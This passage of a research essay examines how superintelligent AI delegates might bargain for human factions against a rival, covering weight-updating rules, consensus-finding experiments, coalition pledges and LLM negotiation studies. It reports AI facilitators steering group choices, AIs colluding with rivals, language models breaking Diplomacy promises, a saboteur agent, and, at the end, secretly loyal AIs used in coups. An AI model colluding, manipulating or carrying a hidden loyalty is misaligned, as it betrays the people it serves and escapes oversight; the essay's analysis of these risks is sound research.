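Harsanyi's theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) models two parties with different beliefs who build a machine together and choose in advance how it will respond to whatever it observes. They look for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that any policy that is better for one party is worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

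Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot that maximized a sum of their utilities with fixed weights could not make the bet, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the colour.

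Critch proved that a machine with a Pareto optimal policy must do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. If p is the probability that a party gave to the observed event, its new share of the weight is

(old weight × p) / (the sum of old weight × p over all parties).

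Suppose the belt and Moon groups agree to start with equal weights. An event then happens that the belt group had given a probability of 0.8 and the Moon group 0.2. Multiplying each group's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the weights become 80 and 20 per cent. If the same thing happens again, they become 94 and 6 per cent. In the earlier example, the delegate would give up the belt at the start, take the mixed deal after one such event, and give up the Moon after two.

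Both groups have reason to accept this in advance. The belt group thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with a weight of 80 and a 20 per cent chance of 20, so it expects 68 on average. The Moon group also expects 68, because it is equally confident that the event won't happen. Each group therefore expects more than the 50 it would have under fixed weights, though they can't both be right. If the groups had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and Critch's rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

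The model assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the Moon group had evidence that the belt group lacked, the belt group might do better to change its mind than to bet. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for information, but leaves open how such a trade would work.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a simulated agent moving around a grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20 per cent chance of failing. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's weight relative to the second's by a quarter. After eight moves, this relative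 weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

The researchers then put the same agent in a world where moves could fail. Its first move failed. The first principal had treated failure as impossible, so its weight dropped to zero, and no later success could restore it. People who are completely certain about a rival's behaviour could lose all their influence over a delegate in the same way.

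### When a rival decides who was right

The most important things a delegate observes may be its rivals' actions, and a rival can choose its actions to shift the weights. If it could read the delegate's code, it would know exactly which actions would do so. Suppose a rival that wants the Moon promises to withdraw its warships from Earth's orbit. The belt group trusts the rival and puts the probability that it will keep its promise at 0.8, while the Moon group puts it at 0.2. If the rival keeps that promise and one more like it, the belt group's weight rises to 94 per cent, and the delegate gives up the Moon.

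The Moon group can protect itself by foreseeing this. If it expects the rival to keep small promises to win a larger concession, it should also give the withdrawal a probability of 0.8, so the weights don't change. Under Critch's rule, people lose influence for failing to predict a rival's behaviour, including its tricks, but not for distrusting its motives. But it would be risky to rely on ordinary people to predict a superintelligence that knows how they will be scored.

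Humans could instead tell the delegate to ignore the rival's actions when it adjusts the weights. By Critch's theorem, if the two groups disagree about what the rival will do, both will expect to do worse under this rule. They might still accept the loss to remove the rival's reason to manipulate the weights.

The losing side may also regret the arrangement. Desai and colleagues used 100 simulated runs to estimate the losing principal's expected reward at each step. That reward fell sharply when the agent turned towards goal 1, and they worried that losing parties would be tempted to stop cooperating. A Moon group with a weight of 6 per cent would get the same from the shared delegate as from no deal, so it would do better to leave if it could get anything by sending its own.

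The Moon group might also feel cheated. If the true chance of the withdrawal was 20 per cent, its estimate was right and it was unlucky. Over many events, weight tends to move towards whoever predicts better, but a bargain over space might depend on only a few events. And people who predicted badly still have the same needs.

One remedy is to guarantee each group a minimum weight. With a floor of 20 per cent, the Moon group would still get the mixed deal after two bad predictions. Both groups would give up part of what they expected to win, but the delegate would be less likely to lose its principals. Critch leaves the general problem open, because the theorem doesn't ensure that each party does better than it could on its own or stop people from lying about their beliefs or how well they could do alone.

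### What other proposals would have a delegate concede

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together, and act where those wishes agree. In the example, the AI would determine whether the Moon group would still hold the Moon sacred after learning and thinking more, and whether the belt group would come to share or respect that view. If both groups would then agree on one deal, the delegate should take it, even if nobody would vote for it today.

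If their wishes still conflicted, the proposal would give the delegate little guidance. An AI with no equals can leave a disputed matter alone, but a delegate that gives no answer by a rival's deadline has in effect refused the deal. People also couldn't easily check a claim about what they would want if they were wiser.

In a moral parliament, the parties keep their disagreements and negotiate. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes one designed for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so even small parties have something to bargain with.

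In a delegate that worked this way, the belt group might have 60 seats and the Moon group 40. If they don't compromise, there is a 60 per cent chance that humanity gives up the Moon and a 40 per cent chance that it gives up the belt. The belt group can then expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, and the Moon group 0.4 × 10 = 4. The mixed deal is worth 9 to the belt group and 5 to the Moon group, so both should vote for it. If the rival withdrew the mixed deal, no compromise between the other two deals would be better for both groups than a random draw, so the draw would decide whether humanity gave up the Moon or the belt.

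Agreement-based approaches select terms that people would accept as fair. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest using Nash's rule to represent the ideal agreement, with non-cooperation as the disagreement point. For one person from each group, the product of the gains is 0 for giving up the Moon, 9 × 5 = 45 for the mixed deal and 6 × 10 = 60 for giving up the belt. Counting everyone in both groups leads to the same choice, so the delegate gives up the belt.

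That answer depends on what each group could get without the other. If the belt group could get 5 by sending its own delegate, its gains from the three deals would be 5, 4 and 1. The products would be 0, 20 and 10, so the mixed deal would win. A group with a good alternative would therefore keep more of what it wants, as in any other bargain.

Working out an ideal agreement can take more time than a negotiation allows. Levine and colleagues would therefore have an AI choose among easier methods, such as following a rule, simulating the bargain or asking people to negotiate in person. The AI should weigh each method's expected result against the time and effort it requires. A delegate might use existing rules for minor concessions and call in human negotiators before giving up the Moon. A rival could make it harder to involve those negotiators by setting short deadlines.

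Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to having one powerful AI maximize humanity's combined preferences. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no developer would have an incentive to build an impartial system, and that central control could let the AI's creators impose their values on everyone. They prefer many AIs, each following standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role. A delegate with a narrow mandate would avoid much of the calculation, since it would bargain over a few issues rather than plan the economy, but its creators could still impose their values.

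Their approach could still guide a single delegate by limiting what it may trade. They suggest, for instance, that copyright holders might have a veto over the copying of their work even if most people want AI to copy it. A similar rule could forbid the delegate from giving up anything a large group holds sacred. This would rule out the first two deals in the example and leave only the belt. Like a veto over basic interests, this rule would encourage false claims, so people would have to agree on a list of sacred things before the talks began.

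### Experiments in finding common ground

Researchers have tested AI on a smaller version of the problem, in which people who disagree look for a statement they can all accept. The best-known early system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes to choose a statement. Participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

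To compare the machine with humans, the researchers made one person in each of 75 groups the mediator, with a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine could match an experienced diplomat.

Using the machine also brought people's opinions closer together. The larger side's lead over the smaller on a question grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements reflected minority views too. The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average and had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements, which rose to 36 per cent after the criticisms.

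In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers can change whose views count by changing how the system combines rankings. Researchers tested several rules in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person. Choosing among these rules is the same political choice as choosing among Harsanyi's weights. The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly because they make it harder to gain influence by exaggerating. Its voting rule also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, though by Arrow's theorem irrelevant options can still affect the result in some cases.

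Whoever writes the options also has power over the result. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) warns that a language model drafting statements can gain control of the agenda, and proposes building fairness into each step of the drafting. One of its methods chooses at random among statements, with probabilities that maximize the product of people's utilities. Another searches for the statement that gives the least satisfied person the highest utility.

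An experiment with real money suggests the concern about influence is justified. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group discussed three charities per round, for five minutes. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high without them. But one facilitator lowered the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. The researchers think the AIs made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them.

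Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. But participation was no more even than before. If people judged a delegate by how well it seemed to listen, they could be satisfied with one that was steering them.

Other systems let people skip the discussion, as a delegate for billions would have to. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where an AI interviews each user and then takes part in debates on the user's behalf. The opinions the AIs wrote for users were more alike when written from memory than when the AIs first interviewed the users on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Users can correct what their AI says, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

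Simulated groups may also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had worked on a logic puzzle together, and let the agents discuss it. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The AI versions of those groups did so 85 per cent of the time in one mode and 96 per cent in another. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar symbols with ordinary words, groups in the second mode still agreed almost every time, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

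This result comes from a logic puzzle rather than a dispute over values, and a superintelligence should predict people much better than these models did. It is still a reason for caution about simulated bargaining, one of the methods Levine and colleagues suggest. If a delegate simulated humanity and found near-unanimous support for a concession, that agreement might be an artifact of the simulation.

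### From a shared statement to a bargaining mandate

A statement everyone can endorse is still far from a bargaining mandate. Both groups in the example might agree that humanity should respect the Moon and secure the resources it needs, but the delegate still wouldn't know how much of the belt to give up to save the far side of the Moon. A mandate must include rates of exchange, a minimum below which the delegate must refuse, and instructions for offers nobody anticipated.

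Low and colleagues found a tradeoff between broad support and practical detail. They compared ten ways of producing a statement and had two AI judges rate how easily a government could act on the results, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Habermolt's own method scored 2.2 and 1.5. Telling a language model to be specific raised the scores to 3.9 and 2.9, but both judges rated the result less representative of users than Habermolt's statement, one much less and the other only slightly. A mandate would need to score at least 4, the level at which a statement specifies who must do what.

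People could instruct a delegate more usefully by choosing between complete packages, such as the three deals in the table, than by endorsing a text, because their choices would show roughly what they would trade for what. The charity experiment came closer to this than the Habermas Machine did, because participants divided a fixed budget and their decisions affected where money went. But the money wasn't their own, and they weren't bargaining with anyone who wanted more of it.

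Publishing the answers would create another problem, because the rival would learn that the Moon group could live with losing the far side and would ask for that first. A minimum that the rival can verify may help the delegate, but with a list of what people are willing to lose, the rival would know what to demand. If the delegate keeps that part of its mandate secret, the public can't check before the talks whether the delegate has understood them. A sample of citizens could inspect it in private, as long as the rival couldn't find out what they had seen.

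## Could several delegates hold together against separate offers?

A single delegate is safe from separate deals because the rival has nobody else to approach. Several delegates might be safe too, if they could make an agreement among themselves and keep it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to coordinate so well that a group of them can behave as one. If rivals can do this, humanity's delegates should be able to as well, since they are also superintelligences. The choice between one delegate and many would then matter much less.

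Several delegates might do better than one. As shown earlier, two delegates do better bargaining separately if the rival needs both, and better united if they can fully replace each other. A pair that could choose whether to unite would get 2/3 of the gain in the first case and 1/2 in the second, while a single delegate would get 1/2 in both. But a rival that could see from their code that they were coordinating might insist on treating them as one party.

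The main objection to this symmetry argument is that delegates could coordinate as well with the rival as with each other. A delegate that can verify another delegate's promises can also verify a rival's, and loyalty to its own faction gives it no reason to prefer human allies. In *AI 2027*, the American AI successfully coordinates with a disloyal Chinese one. Stefan Torges (2021) argues more generally in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between several powerful AIs could fail catastrophically even if each of them were aligned.

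### Merging into one agent

Delegates would be hardest to divide if they merged. *Trade or merge?*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), compares two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that can trade or merge. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners must then keep managers and staff working for the owners' interests rather than their own.

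Dai argued that two AIs could avoid that problem as well, by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and assets. They would need to check its goals only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. They might build it at a site both could watch and transfer their resources gradually, so that neither could gain much by backing out halfway.

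This led Dai to suggest that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, but they might need a trusted third party to enforce the change. Once only two groups remained, no third party would be left to do this.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that an AI that humans can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that humans can't correct, or that they correct in a different way. A delegate that answers to Washington would therefore have trouble merging with one that answers to Beijing, unless the two governments first agreed to share control. Rivals that answer to nobody wouldn't have this problem. Human control would also make it harder for a delegate to merge with a rival, so it protects against the worst separate deals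 but makes complete human unity less likely.

### Would AIs collude?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes the idea that superintelligent systems would inevitably act together. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes that people use many untrusted systems to suggest plans, criticise them and check the results. He argues that collusion becomes harder when it requires many systems and a single defector can ruin it. It also becomes harder when the systems have different histories and opposing objectives, can communicate only through limited channels, and make one decision at a time without seeing what the others do. Designers can create all these conditions, and often have other practical reasons to do so.

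Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities much smarter than humans can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think humans could stop them. They don't need similar goals to gain something by cooperating, as long as their goals aren't exact opposites. Drexler answered that dismissing a whole approach requires something like a theorem. He was claiming that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding others that don't would not prove him wrong.

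Drexler's remedies require someone to control what the systems know and whom they can talk to, and nobody would have that control over rivals in a negotiation. But his conditions help to compare the two alliances open to a delegate. One defection may ruin an alliance of all the human delegates. A separate deal needs only one delegate and a rival, and a rival that is refused can try another delegate. However, the human delegates have more in common with one another than with a rival, since they all serve people who need a habitable Earth.

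Yudkowsky's argument doesn't settle who would ally with whom either. It explains why capable agents wouldn't waste what they could share, but a separate deal that only moves one faction's share to another wastes nothing. Some participants in this debate expect AIs with any concern for humans to recognise one another and form a bloc, much as most democracies fought on the same side in the Second World War. But in August 1939, while Britain and France were negotiating with the Soviet Union for an alliance against Germany, the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany and secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe with it.

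### How loyal must a delegate be?

Concern for other factions could make a delegate refuse a separate deal, if the concern were strong enough. Take a rival that can create a gain of one unit with either of two delegates or with both. If all three share it equally, each gets 1/3. If one delegate and the rival shut out the other faction, they get 1/2 each. Now let the delegate value each unit that goes to the other faction at *a* times a unit for its own. Sharing is worth 1/3 + a/3 to it, so it refuses the separate deal when

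(1 + a)/3 > 1/2, or a > 1/2.

Adding more delegates doesn't change this threshold. With m delegates and one rival, an equal division is worth (1 + a(m − 1))/(m + 1) to each delegate, which is more than 1/2 whenever a is above 1/2. But each delegate has to care about all the others. If one of five delegates cares about only two of the other four, an equal division gives its own faction 1/6 and those two together 2/6, so even if it values them as highly as its own faction, sharing is worth only 1/2, the same as the separate deal.

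The rival can also offer a delegate more than half, up to almost 2/3, because it gains from any separate deal that leaves it more than the 1/3 it would get if everyone shared. Only a delegate that values the other faction as highly as its own would refuse every such offer.

Refusal could be easier if a separate deal would take away something the excluded faction already has, as when the AIs in *AI 2027* arrange to overthrow China's government. It could also be easier if a faction values its first share of space more than its second. The table shows how large *a* must be in each case.

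| Circumstances | Rival offers 1/2 | Rival offers almost 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The excluded faction also loses 1/3 of a unit it already had | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Value rises with the square root of a faction's share | 0.22 | 0.41 |

Nobody knows how much weight a real delegate would give to other factions. Rich countries as a group give less than 0.5 per cent of their national income in official aid, which suggests that their governments give foreigners a weight far below 0.2. If delegates gave other factions similarly little weight, goodwill alone wouldn't keep them together, even when their own factions would benefit little from a larger share.

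A contract could have the same effect as goodwill. Each faction could promise the other a fraction s of whatever it wins. If all three parties share equally, each faction still ends up with 1/3 because the payments cancel out. A delegate that makes a separate deal for 1/2 keeps only (1 − s)/2 for its faction, which is less than 1/3 if s is above 1/3. To resist an offer of almost 2/3, s must be at least 1/2, and at 1/2 the factions split all their winnings equally. The contract partly merges the factions but leaves each delegate under its own principal's control. It fails if the faction that was shut out can't collect what the other owes it.

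So far, we have assumed that the delegates need the rival to create any gain. If they could create the same gain without it, each would get 1/2 from an all-human deal and would also value the other's half. The rival would have to offer one of them more than (1 + a)/2 to win it over, or more than 60 per cent of the gain when a is 0.2. But a rival that would otherwise get nothing might well offer that much.

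### Pledges of no separate deal

Delegates could promise one another to reject separate offers. An example in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) illustrates what such a promise might be worth. Three players divide one unit by majority vote in at most three rounds. Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol third. Suppose Alice is a rival that gets 0.2 if no proposal ever passes, and Bob and Carol are humanity's delegates.

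In the third round, Carol would offer Alice 0.2 for her vote, because Bob would want more for his, and keep 0.8. Bob foresees this, so in the second round he would offer Alice 0.2, keep 0.8 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore expects nothing if the first proposal fails, so Alice can propose to take the whole unit in the first round and Carol has no reason to vote against it. If Bob and Carol had pledged to reject that proposal and share what Bob won in the next round, each would get 0.4. They would have to pledge to share as well as to reject, since Bob would otherwise keep the 0.8.

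The best-known pledge of this kind is the Declaration by United Nations of January 1942, in which 26 governments fighting Germany, Italy or Japan promised "not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies". The main Allies kept it despite some suspicion. In March 1945, American officials met a German general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. The Soviet government, which had no representative there, accused its allies of negotiating behind its back.

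On 28 March 1940, Britain and France promised that neither would make a separate peace. Germany then overran much of France, and a new French government broke the promise by signing an armistice on 22 June. By then, France expected so little from continuing to fight that it was no longer willing to keep its word. A rival that can badly damage one faction may be able to break a pledge between delegates in the same way.

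A pledge can also fail because the injured party needs its ally too much to punish a breach. The alliance of 1778 barred France and the United States from making peace with Britain without each other's consent. In November 1782, American negotiators agreed terms with Britain without consulting the French. They argued that they had kept their promise because the terms would take effect only once France had made peace too. France's foreign minister complained, but France still needed the Americans and soon lent them another six million livres.

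Delegates could discourage breaches by depositing assets that they would forfeit if they left. In the equal-split example, leaving gains a delegate 1/6 if the rival offers 1/2 and almost 1/3 if it offers almost 2/3, so the penalty must be at least that large. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calculates such penalties for a treaty among four countries. Without a penalty, only two countries cooperate. Penalties of less than 0.9 are enough to hold any group of three together, but all four cooperate only if the penalty is at least 1.424, which is what the most tempted country would gain by leaving. A penalty that deters the average faction may therefore be too small to keep every faction from leaving.

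The rules for ending a pledge also matter. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models binding agreements that one member can end alone and agreements that end only if all members consent. It acknowledges that its model leaves out the possibility that a member who can't leave may still break its promise. Delegates could reduce this risk by writing the pledge into their own code, where the others could check it. But if a government can change its delegate's code, the other delegates also have to trust that government.

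A ban on every separate agreement would be too broad. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* that large agreements usually grow out of many smaller ones between two or a few parties. They drew on interviews with humanitarian negotiators and studies of climate conferences. Delegates that promised never to talk to a rival alone would give up this way of making progress. They could instead require each delegate to disclose its talks and let the others approve or reject any deal that affected them.

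### Equal terms and red lines

An equal-terms clause entitles every delegate to the best terms the rival gives any of them. In the asteroid example, the rival bought two claims for about 12 units by paying one delegate much more than the other, and the clause would forbid that unequal payment.

As the earlier calculation for equal offers showed, this protects delegates who each think the other will probably refuse, but not those who each expect the other to accept. The clause also makes the rival more reluctant to concede anything, since it must give every delegate whatever it gives one.

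A rival could also disguise a special favour by offering everyone a benefit that only one faction could use. Trade treaties have long contained equal-terms clauses, known as most-favoured-nation clauses. In the early twentieth century, Germany wanted to cut its tariff on Swiss cattle but not on other countries' cattle, so it offered the lower rate for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month each year grazing above 800 metres.

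A red line is something that no delegate will concede to anyone, such as control of nuclear weapons or help overthrowing another faction's government. Delegates may find red lines easier to accept than a full pledge, because they remain free to bargain separately about everything else. At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure the Soviet Union that its allies wouldn't bargain with Hitler.

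The rival can still use divide and conquer on anything the red lines don't protect. If both delegates in the asteroid example refused to sell more than half of their claims, the rival could buy half of each for about 6 units in total. Red lines are therefore most useful for protecting what a faction can't do without. They also need precise wording, since an AI that had agreed not to overthrow a government might still cut off the computing power the government depended on.

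### Conditional commitments

In the asteroid example, the tactic that required the rival to give up the least was to promise each delegate just over 10 for accepting alone but just over 2 if both accepted. The delegates could respond by each committing to refuse the offer if it could prove that the other would refuse, and to accept it otherwise. A delegate could then no longer expect to accept alone, because the other would find no proof of refusal and would accept too. Each would get about 2 instead of the 10 it would have kept if both had refused.

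Two delegates can both refuse separate offers even if each waits for proof that the other will refuse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result by Critch and others about a program called DupocBot. The program cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot find the proof and cooperate, and no opponent can exploit either of them.

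Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other, as when a company lets outsiders question its AI but not see its code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this as a warning, because AIs meant to check one another might collude. Transparency would help delegates keep their commitments to one another, but it would also help each of them make a separate deal with the rival. The delegates could show their code only to each other, but then the rival couldn't verify their promises to it.

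Conditional commitments can also fail for technical reasons. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early versions required the programs to have identical code. Delegates from different factions would probably have different code, and even identical delegates would stop matching when one government updated its delegate. The paper also reports that letting agents simulate each other can leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

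*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code before playing the prisoners' dilemma. Analysing code proved so unreliable that the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code. AI has since become much better at such analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it. Superintelligent delegates should be better still, but so should a rival looking for a flaw in their commitments.

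### A spokesman who needs ratification

Delegates could also appoint a common spokesman, with each faction keeping a veto over what it negotiates. The rival would then have one party to talk to. The spokesman couldn't promise that any deal would be final, but Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such limits can be an advantage. If a president is free to accept any terms, foreign governments may hold out because they believe the president would rather concede than let the talks fail. They have less reason to hold out if the law forbids the concession and Congress clearly won't change it in time.

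In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, a minimum that the rival could verify raised humanity's share above 30. When several factions must ratify a deal, one of them can set that minimum for all. Suppose two factions have agreed to split the proceeds of any deal equally, and one has bound itself to reject any deal that gives it less than 17. The spokesman must then get at least 34, which the rival would still accept, and the other faction also gets at least 17 without making any threat.

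If the stubborn faction's minimum were 21, an equal division would require 42 units, but the rival would give up only 40 to avoid a war. The factions could still get a deal by dividing their share unequally. For example, the spokesman could ask for 33 and give 21 to the stubborn faction and 12 to the other. Both would get more than the 10 each could expect from a war, but rewarding stubbornness would give every faction a reason to be stubborn.

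Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiations like these as two-level games, in which negotiators reach a provisional agreement with each other and the people they represent decide whether to ratify it. A side's win-set is the set of agreements it would ratify. A small win-set can help a negotiator get better terms, but if the two sides' win-sets don't overlap, no agreement is possible. A negotiator may also misjudge what will pass and make a promise in good faith that the people at home refuse to keep, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A rival that had made concessions in return might trust the negotiator less next time.

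Outsiders can also influence the second level. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Putnam argued that the deal was possible because some people within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. A rival bargaining with humanity's spokesman could likewise look for a faction that already favoured its terms, and try to persuade or reward others who had a vote on ratification.

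The members of the European Union have bargained over trade as a bloc for decades. The European Commission negotiates for them under instructions from the national governments, which must then approve the result. Sophie Meunier (2000), in *What Single Voice?*, studied the bloc's negotiations with the United States and found that the value of a single voice depended on what Europe wanted. Europe was better at resisting change when every member had a veto and the Commission had little freedom, but better at getting the United States to change when a majority of members could decide and the Commission had more freedom.

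Farm subsidies are an example of the first case. In November 1992, the Commission agreed with the United States to cut subsidised food exports. France objected strongly, and the member governments took closer control of the negotiations. The Americans accepted softer terms in December 1993. In the dispute over public procurement, Europe wanted American governments to buy more from European companies. The need to keep all its members together was a handicap there, and Germany made its own arrangement with Washington over telecommunications contracts.

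Air travel shows what can happen without a common negotiator. The United States wanted "open skies" agreements that would remove most limits on flights, and it negotiated with European countries one at a time. The Netherlands signed in 1992. Other countries followed, partly because they feared losing passengers to Dutch airlines and airports. In 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled that parts of several agreements broke European law. By the time the European Union signed a joint agreement with the United States in 2007, American negotiators already had much of what they wanted.

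Meunier's findings suggest that human factions should keep their vetoes if they mainly want to protect what they have, and give their spokesman more freedom if they want a share of something new, such as the resources of space. Europe kept its farm subsidies when trade talks failed, but a human veto wouldn't necessarily preserve anything, because rivals might take what humans were trying to protect if talks failed.

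### What happens when AI agents negotiate in groups

Researchers have begun to test coalitions and vetoes with language models. These models are far less capable than superintelligences, and in the experiments below they can't read one another's code or bind themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about the abilities the symmetry argument depends on. They are more informative about how a group can fail to agree when its members have only ordinary promises and votes.

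*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 2,400 trials in which agents based on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 formed groups. A result counted as stable if no agent would have preferred to move to another group. With ordinary prompts, 41.8 per cent of the results were stable. This rose to 58.4 per cent when the models were asked to reason step by step, and to 73.2 per cent when they were guided through a procedure for comparing coalitions. These models are now old, but the same models formed stable groups much more often with a better procedure, so stability didn't depend on capability alone.

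Greater capability may not make agents more cooperative. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners were more likely to defect when they played a game only once. A final division of space might also happen only once.

The board game Diplomacy tests whether AI agents keep promises that nobody enforces. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked four models that each played France in eight games, using other AIs to judge whether their next moves matched their promises. The models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average. They broke 66 to 76 per cent of promises to support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of promises to stay neutral. A pledge of no separate deal is a promise of restraint, so it may be easier to keep than a promise to help. But breaking promises is a normal part of Diplomacy,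 and the AI judges agreed with one another only moderately.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found that vetoes can protect a faction without helping the group to agree. Three copies of a language model represented different groups and voted on a single final offer. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 games, each played under two conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than no deal. Under a unanimity rule, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone. Each of these games had a possible compromise that would have made all three groups better off, but the agent that chose the final offer rarely put it to a vote.

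In a later experiment with another model, Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. The number of games that ended in a deal benefiting everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. The voters, who never saw these counts, approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the group that stood to lose vetoed every other offer. In all 60 games, that group had already asked for a plan that would have benefited everyone. Human factions with a common spokesman might therefore do better if each could put a proposal to a vote, rather than only reject the spokesman's. But Ali's games had just four plans with known payoffs, and a superintelligent proposer would need little help counting who gained.

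*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a rival trying to divide a group. Five AI agents negotiated over a series of projects, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each game had at least one deal that met the minimum requirements of all four honest agents, so they could have passed it without the saboteur. After every game, the honest agents rated how much they trusted each of the others. By the fifth game, they gave the saboteur the lowest rating in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments.

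Even so, between 47 and 64.5 per cent of the games ended without a deal when the agents had these ratings but no advice on using them. Some honest agents rejected acceptable offers because they hoped for better ones. Others assumed the saboteur's opposition had already made a deal impossible, although their own votes could have saved it. With advice on using the ratings, one model's success rate was up to 23 percentage points higher than without ratings, but the other model improved much less.

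The experiment focused on two models that often failed to agree. Two other models reached agreement in more than 94 per cent of games without trust ratings, though one of them sometimes accepted deals below its minimum. Superintelligent delegates should make fewer such mistakes, but holding out for a better offer isn't always a mistake. If a deal needs all but one of the votes, a rival that votes against it can block it when just one delegate also holds out, even if the rival hasn't won that delegate over.

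## Which arrangement fares better when a delegate is faulty or captured?

Even if humans know how to build loyal AIs, they could make a mistake with a particular delegate, or somebody could take control of it. A faulty delegate has goals that are subtly wrong. For example, if its developers had rewarded it for reaching agreements, it might value agreements for their own sake and give up far too much to get them. A captured delegate does what the small group that seized it wants. In Hibbard's formula, a fault distorts the value that each person places on an outcome, while capture shifts the weights to a few people.

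Capture can be hard to notice. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a secret loyalty might spread. In its scenario, a chief executive replaces a company's engineers with AIs that obey only the chief executive, and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal too. Each generation builds the same loyalty into the next, until armies and governments are using AIs that serve one person. A delegate can also be both captured and faulty. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with an AI that only pretends to obey them, and then lose power to it.

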